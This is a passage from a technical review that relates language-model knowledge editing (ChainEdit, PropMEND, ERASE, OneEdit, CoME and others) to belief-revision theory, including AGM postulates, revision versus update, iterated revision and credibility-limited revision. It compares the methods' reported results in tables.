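Primacy doesn't require this change, because the new information was only about Alice's father. The existing belief about her mother conflicts with it only if the rule is protected. Even then, there are other ways to restore consistency. Perhaps Carol is married to Rose and the model was wrong about Mary. ChainEdit changes Alice's mother because its template for this rule specifies that change.

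The published ratings include the rule that a place is on the same continent as its country, which passed the filter because the language model rated it "usually true". Suppose an edit correctly places Cayenne in France. The program looks up France's continent, gets "Europe", and writes into the model that Cayenne is in Europe, although it is in South America. DepEdit also accepted rules that were only likely, but its researchers had stipulated that the model should follow them.

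RULE-KE's threshold doesn't solve the problem either. A rule with α = 0.9 passes if its condition matches the edit perfectly, and if α is accurate, about one in ten of its conclusions will be false. The program writes these false conclusions in with the same force as the requested fact. A more careful program would treat a conclusion from such a rule as a default, and use it only if the model had no separate information about Alice's mother. Dong and colleagues suggest attaching conditions to the rules.

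Even a rule without exceptions doesn't always determine which fact should change. Suppose siblings always have the same father, and an edit makes A and B siblings. If B's family adopted A, A's father should change, but if A's family adopted B, B's father should change. ChainEdit can store both versions of the rule, but a user or another program has to choose between them.

### Stating what stays fixed

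Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, argue that an edit request is incomplete without a deduction anchor, the part of the old knowledge that stays fixed while one draws the consequences. With K for the old knowledge, E for the edit, A for the anchor and Cn for the set of consequences, their definition has three steps:

1. Compute Cn(A ∪ E), everything that follows from the anchor and the edit.
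2. Find D = {p ∈ K : ¬p ∈ Cn(A ∪ E)}, the old statements that conflict with those consequences.
3. Remove D and add the edit: K′ = Cn((K \ D) ∪ E).

In the short list of facts about Franklin, if the anchor contains London's location and the rules, step 1 makes Franklin a Londoner from the UK. "From New York" and "from the USA" conflict with this, so they are removed. If the anchor instead contains the rules and "Franklin is from the USA", it follows that London is not in the UK. An anchor works like a set of protected rules, except that somebody chooses it for each edit and it can include ordinary facts.

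Liu, Yu and colleagues prove that two convenient defaults fail for edits of this kind. The first leaves the anchor empty, so the only consequences drawn are those of the new fact itself. "From New York" then stays and contradicts "from London" under the one-city rule. The second fills the anchor with every old statement that doesn't contradict the new fact on its own. That includes both "from New York" and the one-city rule, which together contradict the edit. The researchers attribute the first default to most work on model editing and the second to RippleEdits.

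Their definition assumes that K already contains all its consequences, so it has the problem Nebel described for belief sets. Step 3 can keep "or" sentences derived from the old belief that Franklin is not from London, and together these contradict the edit. The simplest way to avoid this is to work from a list of stated facts.

In practice, nobody writes out an anchor. Liu, Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a description of an event that would make each edit true, on the assumption that the description would indicate what else stays the same. Their method, Self-Edit, then works out consequences before training:

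1. The unedited model writes questions related to the event.
2. It answers them with the description in its prompt, and says "I don't know" if the description doesn't settle the answer.
3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to recite the description and then give the answer.

The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and an automatic evaluator scored how well its answers agreed with the event. After 100 edits, Self-Edit scored 0.52 on related questions, compared with 0.32 for fine-tuning on the descriptions alone and 0.36 for the unedited model. With a single description in the prompt, the score was 0.74, but with 59 descriptions it fell to 0.50.

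Self-Edit identified only 32% of the questions that the event left open, and only 30% of its "I don't know" answers were appropriate. A model with this weakness will write in many consequences that don't follow from the event.

### Training the editor to draw consequences

MEND learns from paraphrases of each edited question. Liu, Durrett and Choi replaced the paraphrases with questions about consequences. If the new text is "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK", one question asks in what year the prime minister was born. The main term of the training loss for their editor, PropMEND, is

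−(1/P) Σ log p̃(aᵢ | qᵢ)

where p̃ is the edited model and the sum runs over P questions qᵢ with answers aᵢ. After training, PropMEND receives only the new text and has to compute a change to the weights that lets the model answer such questions.

Li and colleagues had tried nearly the same idea when they retrained MEND, and it failed. PropMEND also learns from every word of the new text and changes lower layers than standard MEND. Both differences helped, but the choice of questions mattered most. In a version that changed fewer layers, replacing the consequence questions with paraphrases reduced accuracy from 56.7% to 10.6%.

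Liu, Durrett and Choi found that 31.9% of the questions in their RippleEdits test set had an answer that appeared word for word in the edit, so a model could answer them by copying. After further training on the new fact, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 76.0% on these questions but only 7.8% on the others, slightly below the unedited model. On the other questions, PropMEND and putting the fact in the prompt each scored 22.4%, compared with 12.7% for MEMIT. Scores on these questions were low partly because the model often lacked the other facts it needed.

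A second test used famous entities that the model had already learned about. In one item, Adam Jacobson, an invented person, was born in the USA, and the model had to name the currency of his country of birth. The table shows the percentage of such questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly, split by whether the entities and relations had occurred in the editor's training.

| Method | Both familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
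|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Best earlier method | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 11.2 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| Larger PropMEND | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| Fact in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

The larger version had 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model it edited, and was trained on 30,000 examples instead of 4,000. These changes made it almost perfect on familiar material but didn't help when the entities and relations were both new. PropMEND seems to have learned how to pass an edit along particular relations, such as from a country to its currency, but much less about how to draw conclusions in general. As Li and colleagues interpret it, primacy covers relations the editor has never seen.

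PropMEND's edits also lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 83.0% on simple questions about the new entities, such as what currency a given country uses. The tests covered only one edit at a time, and preliminary trials suggested that the edits made longer answers worse.

### Keeping the facts outside the weights

If the facts are in a list of sentences, a program can change them without disturbing the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, built a system called ERASE that revises such a list whenever a new document arrives:

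1. It retrieves the stored facts most similar to the document.
2. A language model decides whether the document supports each fact, leaves it unaffected or makes it false.
3. The language model tries to rewrite each false fact as a true one, using the document and the retrieved facts that still hold.
4. It extracts new facts from the document and adds them to the list.

For example, the list might contain "Mary is coworkers with Bob" and "Quinn works at Amazon". If a document reports that Mary has moved to Amazon, ERASE can rewrite the first fact as "Mary is coworkers with Quinn". Each entry also records when the program found it to be true or false.

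By the end of a stream of news articles, ERASE was more accurate than ordinary retrieval, which only adds documents, by 13 points with the language model Mixtral and about 6 points with Llama 3. In invented conversations where each change was stated outright, it also beat a system that stored separate facts but never revised them. It had no such advantage in conversations where changes had to be inferred. For facts that had changed at least twice in these conversations, ERASE with Mixtral was right 27.2% of the time, compared with 30.2% for the system without revision and 54.3% with the whole conversation in the prompt.

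The failures often began in the first step. A fact can depend on a document without resembling it, so the retriever misses the fact. A truth maintenance system would find such a fact by following the recorded reasons, but ERASE doesn't record them. The language models also made mistakes in the rewriting step, and errors in the list could accumulate over time.

Revising the list takes about 42,000 tokens for each part of a conversation. Each question then takes about 1,700 tokens, compared with 7,300 if the whole conversation is in the prompt, so revising the list uses fewer tokens overall after about eight questions per part.

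In *Knowledge Updating?*, He, Song and Sun (2025) leave out the revision step. Their method, selective contextual reasoning, retrieves a few stored facts for each question and asks the model to pick the relevant one or reply that none is relevant. The model then answers with the chosen fact in its prompt.

They compared this with ten editors, each of which made all the edits in a dataset one after another before the test. The table shows percentage results for Llama 3.1 8B on 839 counterfactual edits. Among the editors, the best averages came from AlphaEdit and GRACE, which stores edits as internal vectors in a separate codebook.

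| Method | New facts stated | Reworded questions | Old correct answers kept | Consequences and aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 58.5 | 42.4 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
| GRACE | 95.4 | 0.1 | 98.4 | 8.0 |
| Selective contextual reasoning | 92.4 | 83.6 | 98.0 | 35.3 |

The comparison puts the editors at a disadvantage, because six of the ten were not designed for long sequences of edits. But retrieval also did best in a test that checked whether each edit had been applied. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that retrieval scored 0.438 on *RippleEdits* questions for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.145 for ROME and 0.168 for AlphaEdit.

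Storing a new fact in a list doesn't guarantee primacy for the system as a whole, because the model still has to choose the right fact and use it. With Llama 2, selective contextual reasoning gave only 52.3% of the new facts, even though the list contained all of them.

### Comparing the repairs

| Approach | Source of the rules | How far it follows consequences | Damage to other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
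| Forward and backward chaining | The experimenters | One rule with two premises | With MEMIT, 13 to 31 points fewer implications unchanged |
| RULE-KE | Wikidata | One rule per conclusion | Slight loss where nothing had changed |
| ChainEdit | Wikidata, filtered by a model and by people | One rule per conclusion | Small changes in specificity, but false conclusions when a rule has exceptions |
| Self-Edit | The model's reading of an event | As far as its own questions go | Answers to open questions that the event doesn't settle |
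| PropMEND | Learned from practice questions | Mostly along familiar relations | Up to 7 points on simple questions |
| ERASE | The model's reading of a document | Stored facts that resemble the document | 2 to 4 points on unchanged facts, compared with ordinary retrieval |
| Selective contextual reasoning | The model, while answering | As far as it can reason from one retrieved fact | Up to 6% of old correct answers |

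A person can inspect explicit rules and remove bad ones. Retrieval needs no list of rules and does less damage, but the model has to repeat the inference for every question and may reach different conclusions each time.

Writing conclusions in also makes later corrections harder. Suppose the edited model names Mary as Alice's mother only because the program derived this from Carol's marriage, and the record of that marriage turns out to be wrong. To correct the answer, the program has to find everyone whose father is Carol, the backward search that RULE-KE found difficult. RULE-KE, ChainEdit and ERASE all store a derived conclusion without the premises and rule that led to it, so after the edit it looks like any other stated fact.

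## What happens when facts change over time or edits contradict each other?

An edit may be needed because the model was wrong or because the world has changed. The first case calls for revision, and the second for what Katsuno and Mendelzon call update. Both operations must accept the new statement, but they can differ in which old beliefs they keep.

In *On the Semantics of Theory Change*, Revesz (1993) uses a jury to illustrate the difference between revising and updating beliefs. A distant relative testifies that the defendant was a social drinker, and a close relative then says that the defendant was an alcoholic. The jury should revise, because the second witness gives a more reliable account of the same facts. But if one witness says that the defendant bought a gun in January and another says that the defendant sold it in February, the jury should update, because both can be right.

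### Revision and update

Both operations choose among the possible worlds in which the new statement μ is true. Revision picks the ones closest to the old knowledge ψ as a whole. Update goes through the worlds that ψ allows one at a time, finds the μ-worlds closest to each, and puts the results together. With Mod(x) for the set of worlds in which x is true, and Min for the closest ones, the two are

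revision: Mod(ψ ∘ μ) = Min(Mod(μ), ≤ψ)

update: Mod(ψ ⋄ μ) = ⋃ Min(Mod(μ), ≤I), taken over every world I in Mod(ψ)

Suppose a room has two lamps, a and b, and exactly one is on. The old knowledge allows two worlds, {a} and {b}. The new information is that lamp a is on.

- If somebody has looked into the room and reported this, the right operation is revision. The world {a} fits both the old knowledge and the report, so lamp b is off.
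- If somebody has gone in and made sure that lamp a is on, the right operation is update. Starting from {a}, nothing changes. Starting from {b}, the closest world with lamp a on is {a, b}. Lamp b may therefore be on or off.

Unlike the action, the report is evidence about which of the two old worlds was the real one. *Logics for belief base updating* notes that the two operations differ markedly in cases like this, where the new information neither contradicts the old knowledge nor follows from it. Their formulas give the same result if the old knowledge allows only one world and both operations measure distance in the same way. The result in the four-atom Franklin example is therefore the same whether the edit corrects a mistake or records a move.

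Revesz also shows that no operator can be both a revision operator and an update operator. A program therefore needs information about which kind of change a new statement describes.

### When the old answer becomes history

The usual edit request has no dates, so it does not indicate whether the old answer was a mistake or has become history.

Dates make the difference between an update and a correction clear. "Donald Trump was president from 2017 to 2021" and "Joe Biden became president in 2021" are compatible, so a model that learns the second should give up only the belief that Trump is still president. If an edit instead corrected a mistake about who won the 2016 election, the model would have to replace its old answer for the whole term. Only the correction should change the model's answer about who signed a law in 2018.

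In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue that research on model editing conflates the two cases. After they used MEMIT to change GPT-J's answer about the current president from Trump to Biden, the model still named Barack Obama as the former president, leaving Trump out of the sequence.

To measure this, they built a benchmark called ATOKE from 8,820 chains of dated facts, such as the teams an athlete has played for. Each chain starts with the most recent fact that GPT-J could recall and ends with an invented future one. They edited the model to state the next fact in the chain, and included that fact's dates in the edit prompt. Then they asked about the current fact and the earlier one, either giving the dates or using words such as "previous". The table shows the percentage of correct answers after a single edit. METO is their own method.

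| Editor | Current fact | Earlier fact, dates given | Earlier fact, "previous" | Current fact, with METO | Earlier fact, dates given, with METO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 80.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 83.3 | 30.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 20.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 86.4 | 30.3 |

The editing methods satisfied primacy, but the model lost the earlier facts. GPT-J could recall those facts before editing, so the edits must have caused most of this loss. The questions with "previous" are weaker evidence because Yin and colleagues give no scores for the unedited model, which may have failed many of them too.

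Models edited with ROME or MEMIT probably give the new answer for every period because dates that come after the subject cannot influence the key. They ignore "not" for the same reason. Ordinary locality tests miss the damage to answers about other periods because they use questions about other facts.

METO edits the old and new facts together, each with its dates, and trains the model to produce a fact's dates when prompted with the fact. When Yin and colleagues applied a chain of edits one at a time and then tested the model on all the earlier facts, the three editors scored below 0.3% without METO and between 16% and 22% with it. But METO treats the old fact as more new information instead of preserving what the model had already learned. MEMIT's score on the current fact also fell by 13 points with METO.

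These results are from 2023 and concern one older model. A system that keeps its facts in a list outside the model can avoid the problem more simply by storing dates with them, as ERASE does.

### What a sequence of revisions should preserve

Suppose one edit moves Franklin from New York to London and a second moves him to Paris. Primacy requires the model to accept London after the first edit and Paris after the second, when London no longer has special standing.

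AGM theory offers little guidance on which beliefs, other than the newest, should survive repeated revision. A revision produces a new belief set but not the plausibility ordering needed for the next revision, and the postulates do not relate that ordering to the previous one.

In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed that revision should instead change a belief state, which includes a person's beliefs and also how the person would respond to further information. They added four postulates, which Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, set out. Each concerns someone who learns one statement and then another:

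1. If the second statement entails the first, the final beliefs are the same as if the person had learned only the second.
2. If the second statement contradicts the first, the same holds.
3. If learning only the second would have led the person to believe the first, the person still believes the first after learning both.
4. If learning only the second would not have led the person to reject the first, learning both does not do so either.

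Learning a statement must not change the plausibility order among the possible worlds where it is true, or among those where it is false. It must also never make a world where the statement is false more plausible relative to one where it is true.

The second postulate fits repeated edits best. Suppose one edit changes Franklin's home city from New York to London, and a second changes it to Paris. Nobody is from two cities, so "Paris" contradicts "London", and the final beliefs should be the same as if the first edit had never happened. If the second edit instead restores New York, all the original beliefs should return, because they already included "Franklin is from New York" and revising them by it would have changed nothing.

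Dalal's operator violates the second postulate. Suppose a person believes that both lamps are on, a report says that both are off, and a better report then says that at least one is on. The last report contradicts the one before, so by the second postulate the person should again believe that both are on. Because Dalal's operator keeps no record of earlier beliefs, it starts from the current belief that both are off, flips one atom, and concludes that exactly one lamp is on. Jin and Thielscher show that full meet revision also violates the second postulate but satisfies the other three.

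Even together, the four postulates allow some strange results. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, an unfamiliar animal looks like a bird, and an observer sees that it is red as it comes closer. An expert then examines it and finds that it is a mammal. The observer should still believe that it is red, since its colour has nothing to do with whether it is a bird. Natural revision, which changes the ordering as little as possible, satisfies all four postulates but drops the belief that the animal is red. Jin and Thielscher propose a further postulate, independence, to rule this out.

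Lexicographic revision, at the other extreme, ranks every world where the new statement is true above every world where it is false, so the statement survives any later one that is logically compatible with it. Researchers call this the strong primacy of update. Jin and Thielscher consider it suitable only for someone with full confidence in the new evidence.

Editors need something like this stronger principle, because an edit about Franklin should not undo an earlier edit about Demi Moore. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, Llama 3 8B received 1,000 successive edits on each of three datasets. Afterward, the model edited with MEMIT produced none of the new facts, the one edited with ROME produced at most 5%, and the one edited with AlphaEdit produced 71% to 98%.

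Edits made at the same time can also interfere with each other. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) suggests that an edit with the target "Russian" can lower the probability of "English" enough to make another edit with the target "English" fail. Some of these failed edits began to work after further fine-tuning on other material. Successful edits tended to survive the fine-tuning if their target was a common word such as "piano", and to disappear if it was a rare one such as "Lecanorales". The postulates of belief revision don't make a belief's survival depend on how common its words are.

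### Traces of earlier edits in the weights

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, tested directly what remains of an earlier edit, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They ran three kinds of test:

- Two edits change the same fact, first from o₁ to o₂ and then from o₂ to o₃.
- Two edits change the same fact from opposite ends. The first makes Jacques the husband of Marie, and the second gives Jacques a different spouse.
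- Two edits change a fact and then change it back. The fact has several correct answers, such as the awards a person has received, and the test checks what happened to the ones that nobody edited.

The table shows results for GPT-J, in per cent. The two middle columns show how much the probability of the first edit's answer falls after the second edit. The lower and higher figures in the last column come from two sets of facts, which differ in how closely the temporary answer resembled the correct ones.

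| Editor | Second answer more probable than the first | Fall in first answer, same fact edited twice | Fall in first answer, edited from opposite ends | Other correct answers less probable after editing there and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 96.4–97.5 |
| MEND | 95.9 | 82.4 | 60.7 | 87.6–91.0 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 94.3 | 0.1 | 67.4–79.0 |
| MEMIT | 99.6 | 88.9 | −1.2 | 56.9–72.0 |

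When two edits changed the same fact in the same form, the later edit nearly always took precedence, although MEND and MEMIT left the first edit's answer with more than a tenth of its earlier probability. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT reduced that probability by only 32%.

In the test with Jacques, ROME and MEMIT left the first edit almost untouched. Both methods attach an edit to its subject, which was Marie in the first edit and Jacques in the second. The model therefore stored two facts that contradict each other if each person has one spouse and marriage is mutual. This is another failure to draw the consequences of an edit, but here the outdated fact came from an earlier edit.

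The results in the last column conflict with the second Darwiche–Pearl postulate, which implies that changing a fact and then changing it back should have no effect. But the column counts any fall in probability, however small. Random drift alone would make about half of the answers less probable, so MEMIT's 56.9% is weak evidence of systematic damage. The figures for fine-tuning and MEND are much too high for random drift to explain.

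Zhoubo Li and colleagues reduced the damage by naming several correct answers as targets when they changed the fact back. With MEMIT on GPT-J, the share of less probable answers fell below 4%. On the harder set of facts, however, edit success fell from 99.7% to 80.3%.

### Removing the old answer

A program can also undo the first edit before making the second. Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *OneEdit*, keep a knowledge graph beside the model and store the weight change that each edit made. When a new edit conflicts with an earlier one, the program:

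1. finds the earlier fact in the graph;
2. subtracts its stored weight change from the model;
3. replaces the fact in the graph;
4. edits the new fact into the model.

Removing the old edit before applying the new one satisfies the second postulate by construction if there were no other edits in between, because the model first returns to its state before the old edit. If there were other edits, the postulate is satisfied only approximately. An editor such as MEMIT computes each change from the current weights, so the edits made in between still depend on the removed edit.

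Zhang and colleagues tested cases in which two or three users, one after another, changed the same fact to different answers. The table shows the scores for two users, in per cent. "One step away" means questions that combine the new fact with one other fact.

| Model and method | New fact stated | Unrelated answers unchanged | Questions one step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.8 | 42.1 | 39.9 |
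| GPT-J, OneEdit with MEMIT | 83.3 | 98.9 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, MEMIT | 97.2 | 99.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, OneEdit with MEMIT | 85.1 | 99.3 | 67.1 |

On GPT-J, undoing the first edit seems to have protected unrelated answers, but on Qwen2-7B those answers hadn't been damaged. The gains on questions one step away probably came instead from OneEdit writing neighbouring facts from its graph into the model. With OneEdit, both models stated fewer of the new facts than with MEMIT alone. They had stated at least 95% of them when OneEdit made only one edit per fact, so repeated edits weakened primacy somewhat. The experiment didn't measure how often the first user's answer survived.

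*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) also found that one can undo chosen edits and largely preserve the others if the number of edits is moderate. Editing a fact back to its old answer was more likely to damage the remaining edits.

The old answer usually comes from the model's original training, where no stored change exists to subtract. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *CoME*, estimate one. Besides MEMIT's vector z for the new answer, CoME computes the change δ′ that would make the model give the old one, and δ″, the part of δ′ that the two answers have in common. It then uses

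z′ = z − α(δ′ − δ″)

with α = 0.1, and changes only the fifth of the entries where the subtraction is largest. The shared part stays because it presumably helps the model answer the question at all.

Adding CoME to MEMIT brought small gains. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, it raised the share of cases in which the new answer was more probable than the old one from 98.9% to 99.4%, and from 88.6% to 91.1% for reworded questions. Locality fell by half a point. With Llama 3 on another dataset, CoME slightly lowered MEMIT's edit success.

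Later work suggests that CoME can make the new answer the usual one and still leave the old answer recoverable. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, got edited models to return to their original answer for 80% of the edited facts in a test set, without changing the weights. Models edited with CoME did so about as often as those edited with MEMIT (80% and 81% on average over three models). Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer does not prove that the old knowledge is still intact inside the model.

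A model can also give its old answer when the prompt contains the new fact. LightEdit, the method in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, stores new facts outside the model and adds the relevant ones to each question. It then lowers the probability of the first token of the old answer. On the zsRE dataset, this suppression raised the share of new facts the model stated from 89.8% to 95.4%. On reworded questions in Counterfact, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 81.8%. Stronger suppression was harmful, and at the highest setting the zsRE score fell to 86.9%, lower than with no suppression.

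An editor should remove the old answer when correcting a mistake, but often not when updating a fact that has changed. When a new president takes office, OneEdit deletes the previous one from its graph, so the history is lost there as well. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that removal may be undesirable for facts that were once true. An editor that handled both cases would have to erase mistakes but record outdated facts as formerly true, and it would need dates or an explanation of the change to tell them apart.

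### Sequences of revisions in a prompt

When updates are given in a prompt, the whole sequence of statements stays available to the model, so it could in principle output both the current fact and its history. It only has to identify which statements still hold.

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests how well models do this. It turns six AGM postulates and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates into 2,400 artificial scenarios of varying logical complexity, and applies them to seven language models. All seven usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, so they did well on success and consistency. They often failed on two other postulates:

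- Preservation, which requires beliefs unrelated to the new information to stay the same.
- Inclusion, which the benchmark treats as a test of minimal change. In AGM theory it forbids a revision to add anything that does not follow from the old beliefs together with the new statement.

When the new information was in the prompt, the models changed beliefs that it did not affect. The usual failure with edited weights is the opposite, where old conclusions tend to survive when they should change.

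Over several rounds, the models kept information that a later statement had retracted and gave up unrelated beliefs. If the later statement contradicts the earlier one, keeping the earlier one violates the second Darwiche–Pearl postulate, because the earlier statement should then make no difference. Models often made a different error when Park and colleagues withdrew supporting evidence, abandoning a conclusion that still had other support.

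Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over repeated rounds. Both date from early 2025, so newer models may do better. Still, a good score on one revision does not reliably predict how well a model will handle the tenth.

Testing for success presupposes that the model should accept every new statement. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) points out that in longer interactions, some of the information a model receives should change its beliefs, some should leave them unchanged, and some it should ignore.

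## When should new information not take precedence?

Some new statements are false, and the old beliefs can be good evidence that they are. A rule that always accepts the new statement ignores that evidence. Fermé (1999), in *Revising the AGM Postulates*, discusses a proposal to drop this rule, known as the success postulate, and quotes Isaac Levi's objection to the rule that people sometimes question the new input and keep their background beliefs, and sometimes question both.

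Belief-revision theories that allow a new statement to be rejected are called non-prioritized. They differ in which beliefs they protect and in whether they allow a statement to be accepted in part.

### Refusing all or part of a statement

In 1997 David Makinson proposed screened revision, which makes some beliefs immune. Let X be a set of potential core beliefs, so that X ∩ K contains the core beliefs a person actually holds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, the result of learning p is

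K ∗ p if p is consistent with X ∩ K, and K otherwise

where ∗ may not remove anything in X ∩ K. Suppose the only core belief about Franklin is that nobody is from two cities. "Franklin is from London" is consistent with this rule, so the person accepts it and drops New York. "Franklin is from both New York and London" contradicts the rule, so the person's beliefs stay as they were.

Makinson also considered a core that varies with the new statement and contains every belief ranked above that statement in some ordering. The same belief could then rule out one new statement but be given up to accept another.

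Credibility-limited revision, by Hansson, Fermé, Cantwell and Falappa, starts instead from a set C of statements that the person would find credible. The result of learning p is

K ∗ p if p ∈ C, and K otherwise

In Fermé's example, a listener believes Marco when he says that he is having lunch with his father today, but doesn't believe Elías when he says that he is having lunch with King Gustav. The king does have lunch with people, so Elías's claim need not contradict any core belief, but it is too far from what the listener believes.

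*Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) argues that a credible statement can entail one that is not credible on its own. It adapts the example of the royal lunch. A man says that his five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today, and the listener doesn't believe him. The man adds that the king visited a local school, and now the listener does. The two statements together are credible, yet they entail the first, which was not credible alone.

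To model this, they give each possible world w a lower rank L(w) and an upper rank U(w), with smaller numbers for more plausible worlds. Revising by p keeps each p-world whose lower rank is no greater than the upper rank of any p-world. The lower rank may exceed the upper one, which marks a world as dissonant, meaning that it does not hang together. Here is a small example with invented ranks:

| World | L | U |
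|---|---|---|
| Lunch with the king, no school visit | 3 | 1 |
| Lunch with the king, school visit | 2 | 2 |

If the listener hears only about the lunch, both worlds are candidates. The smallest upper rank is 1, and neither lower rank is that small, so no world remains and the listener rejects the claim. If the listener hears about the lunch and the visit together, only the second world is a candidate. Its lower rank equals its upper rank, so the listener accepts both statements. Booth and Varzinczak also describe a version that keeps success and gives up consistency. In that version, the empty result means that the listener needs to repair their beliefs, for example by asking for an explanation.

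Rejecting a whole statement can conflict with another AGM postulate. Suppose a listener refuses to believe that a dinosaur is alive in Australia, but has no opinion on whether a tree from the time of the dinosaurs is still alive there. Someone then claims that both are alive, and the listener rejects the whole claim, learning nothing about the tree. But rejecting the dinosaur alone would leave the listener's beliefs unchanged, and the tree is compatible with those beliefs, so the AGM postulate about conjunctions requires the listener to accept the tree. Credibility-limited revision therefore applies that postulate only when the listener accepts the first half of the conjunction. This restriction seems right, because someone who reports a living dinosaur is not a reliable source on old trees.

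In other cases, part of an incredible report is worth keeping. Fermé describes a parent whose son says that a dinosaur has broken grandma's vase in the living room. The parent will probably believe that the vase is broken. If the dinosaur makes the report incredible, credibility-limited revision rejects all of it, including the vase. Selective revision, by Fermé and Hansson, first replaces the statement with an acceptable part of it:

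K ∘ p = K ∗ f(p)

Usually f(p) is something that p entails, so the replacement adds no information. If f never changes anything, the operation is ordinary AGM revision.

The difficult part is choosing f. Eloranta, Hakli and colleagues (2008), in *Accommodative Belief Revision*, suggest revising the claim by what the listener knows for certain, and then revising the listener's beliefs by the result. With N for that knowledge, the operation is

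K ⊗ p = K ∘ (p ∗ N)

The step in brackets applies primacy in reverse by treating the speaker's claim as the old belief and the listener's knowledge as the new information. Eloranta and colleagues describe the result as an estimate of what the speaker would have said if they had known what the listener knows.

In one example, Amy reports seeing a three-toed woodpecker with a red forehead and a red rump. The listener knows that this species has no red in either place. Amy may have got the species wrong, or she may have got the species right and both markings wrong. Dalal's operator selects the first explanation because it changes only one claim in her report, while the second changes two. Satoh's operator keeps both explanations because neither set of changes contains the other. A more cautious listener might conclude only that Amy saw some kind of bird.

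### Trusting a source on some subjects

In these theories, whether to accept a statement depends on its content, but people also consider who is speaking. Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, describes a patient whose doctor diagnoses a throat infection and adds that the jewel in the patient's necklace is not a diamond. The patient should believe the diagnosis and more or less ignore the remark about the jewel.

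Hunter represents trust by dividing the possible worlds into groups. The patient trusts the doctor to tell apart worlds in different groups, but not worlds in the same group. Here there are two groups, one with the worlds where the patient is ill and one with the others. Each contains a world where the jewel is a diamond and a world where it isn't. Revision then has two steps:

1. Take every group that contains a world in which the doctor's whole statement is true.
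2. Among all the worlds in those groups, choose the most plausible.

The doctor's statement is true only in the world where the patient is ill and the jewel is fake. This world is grouped with the one where the patient is ill and the jewel is real, so the jewel may still be real. If the patient initially believed the jewel was real and ranks worlds by flips, as Dalal does, the patient ends up believing that they are ill and the jewel is real. This is a form of selective revision in which f depends on the speaker.

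The patient learns nothing from the doctor if all the worlds are in one group. If each world has its own group, the patient trusts the doctor about everything, and Hunter shows that the operation is then ordinary AGM revision. Primacy thus describes how to treat a source one trusts completely on every subject. To handle conflicts between trusted sources, Hunter replaces the groups with distances that measure how strongly the patient trusts each source to distinguish two worlds.

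### Does primacy apply only after acceptance?

Gärdenfors defended success in a way that makes most of these examples irrelevant. On his view, a belief set contains what a person accepts, meaning treats as true, and the person revises by a statement only after coming to accept it. The listener who doubts the lunch with the king therefore does not revise by that statement.

The defence fits several of the rival theories well. Credibility-limited revision satisfies success for every statement in C. Selective revision always produces beliefs that entail f(p), so it satisfies success for the part of the statement that the person accepted. In both theories, the person first decides what to accept, and a standard AGM revision follows.

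In *Belief Revision: A Critique*, Friedman and Halpern call this view reasonable but object that people often forget how much it leaves out. In their example, a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa, and they land at the same time. One such experiment will probably not persuade the scientist that weight makes no difference, but repeated experiments might. Whether to accept the new statement depends on what the scientist already believes and how firmly. An AGM revision needs the same kind of information to decide which old beliefs to give up, so it is artificial to treat acceptance as settled beforehand.

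Hansson's semi-revision doesn't separate the two decisions at all. It works on a belief base A:

A ? p = (A + p)!

The plus sign adds p to the list, and the exclamation mark removes enough of the less valuable sentences to make the list consistent. Suppose the list contains "Franklin is from New York" and the rule that nobody is from two cities. Adding "Franklin is from London" makes it inconsistent, so the operation drops the least valuable of the three sentences, which may be the new one. Defenders of the success postulate cannot describe this as acceptance followed by revision, because the same step decides what to accept and what to give up.

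Friedman and Halpern conclude that one has to say what kind of information is arriving. If it comes from reliable sensors, the person knows each observation to be true, and the success postulate holds. But then nobody can observe p and later observe not-p, so it makes little sense for AGM theory to allow revision by any statement at any time. If observations are only evidence, the person has to weigh them against old beliefs, and the postulate can fail.

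They also mention that success can be kept with an unreliable sensor by treating the sensor's reading as the observation. The patient can fully accept that the doctor said the jewel was not a diamond and still doubt that it is fake. As with Jeffrey's rule, whether primacy holds depends on how one describes the new information.

### Edits without a source or a context

An edit request doesn't allow for this redescription. A typical one pairs the prompt "The Space Needle is in" with the answer "London". *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* points out that a person would normally also have some idea of the claim's source, the evidence for it and the topic of conversation. Some claims hardly have a definite meaning without this context. For example, whether half of Americans live "paycheck to paycheck" depends on whether the phrase covers somebody with $20 left after expenses, or $1,000.

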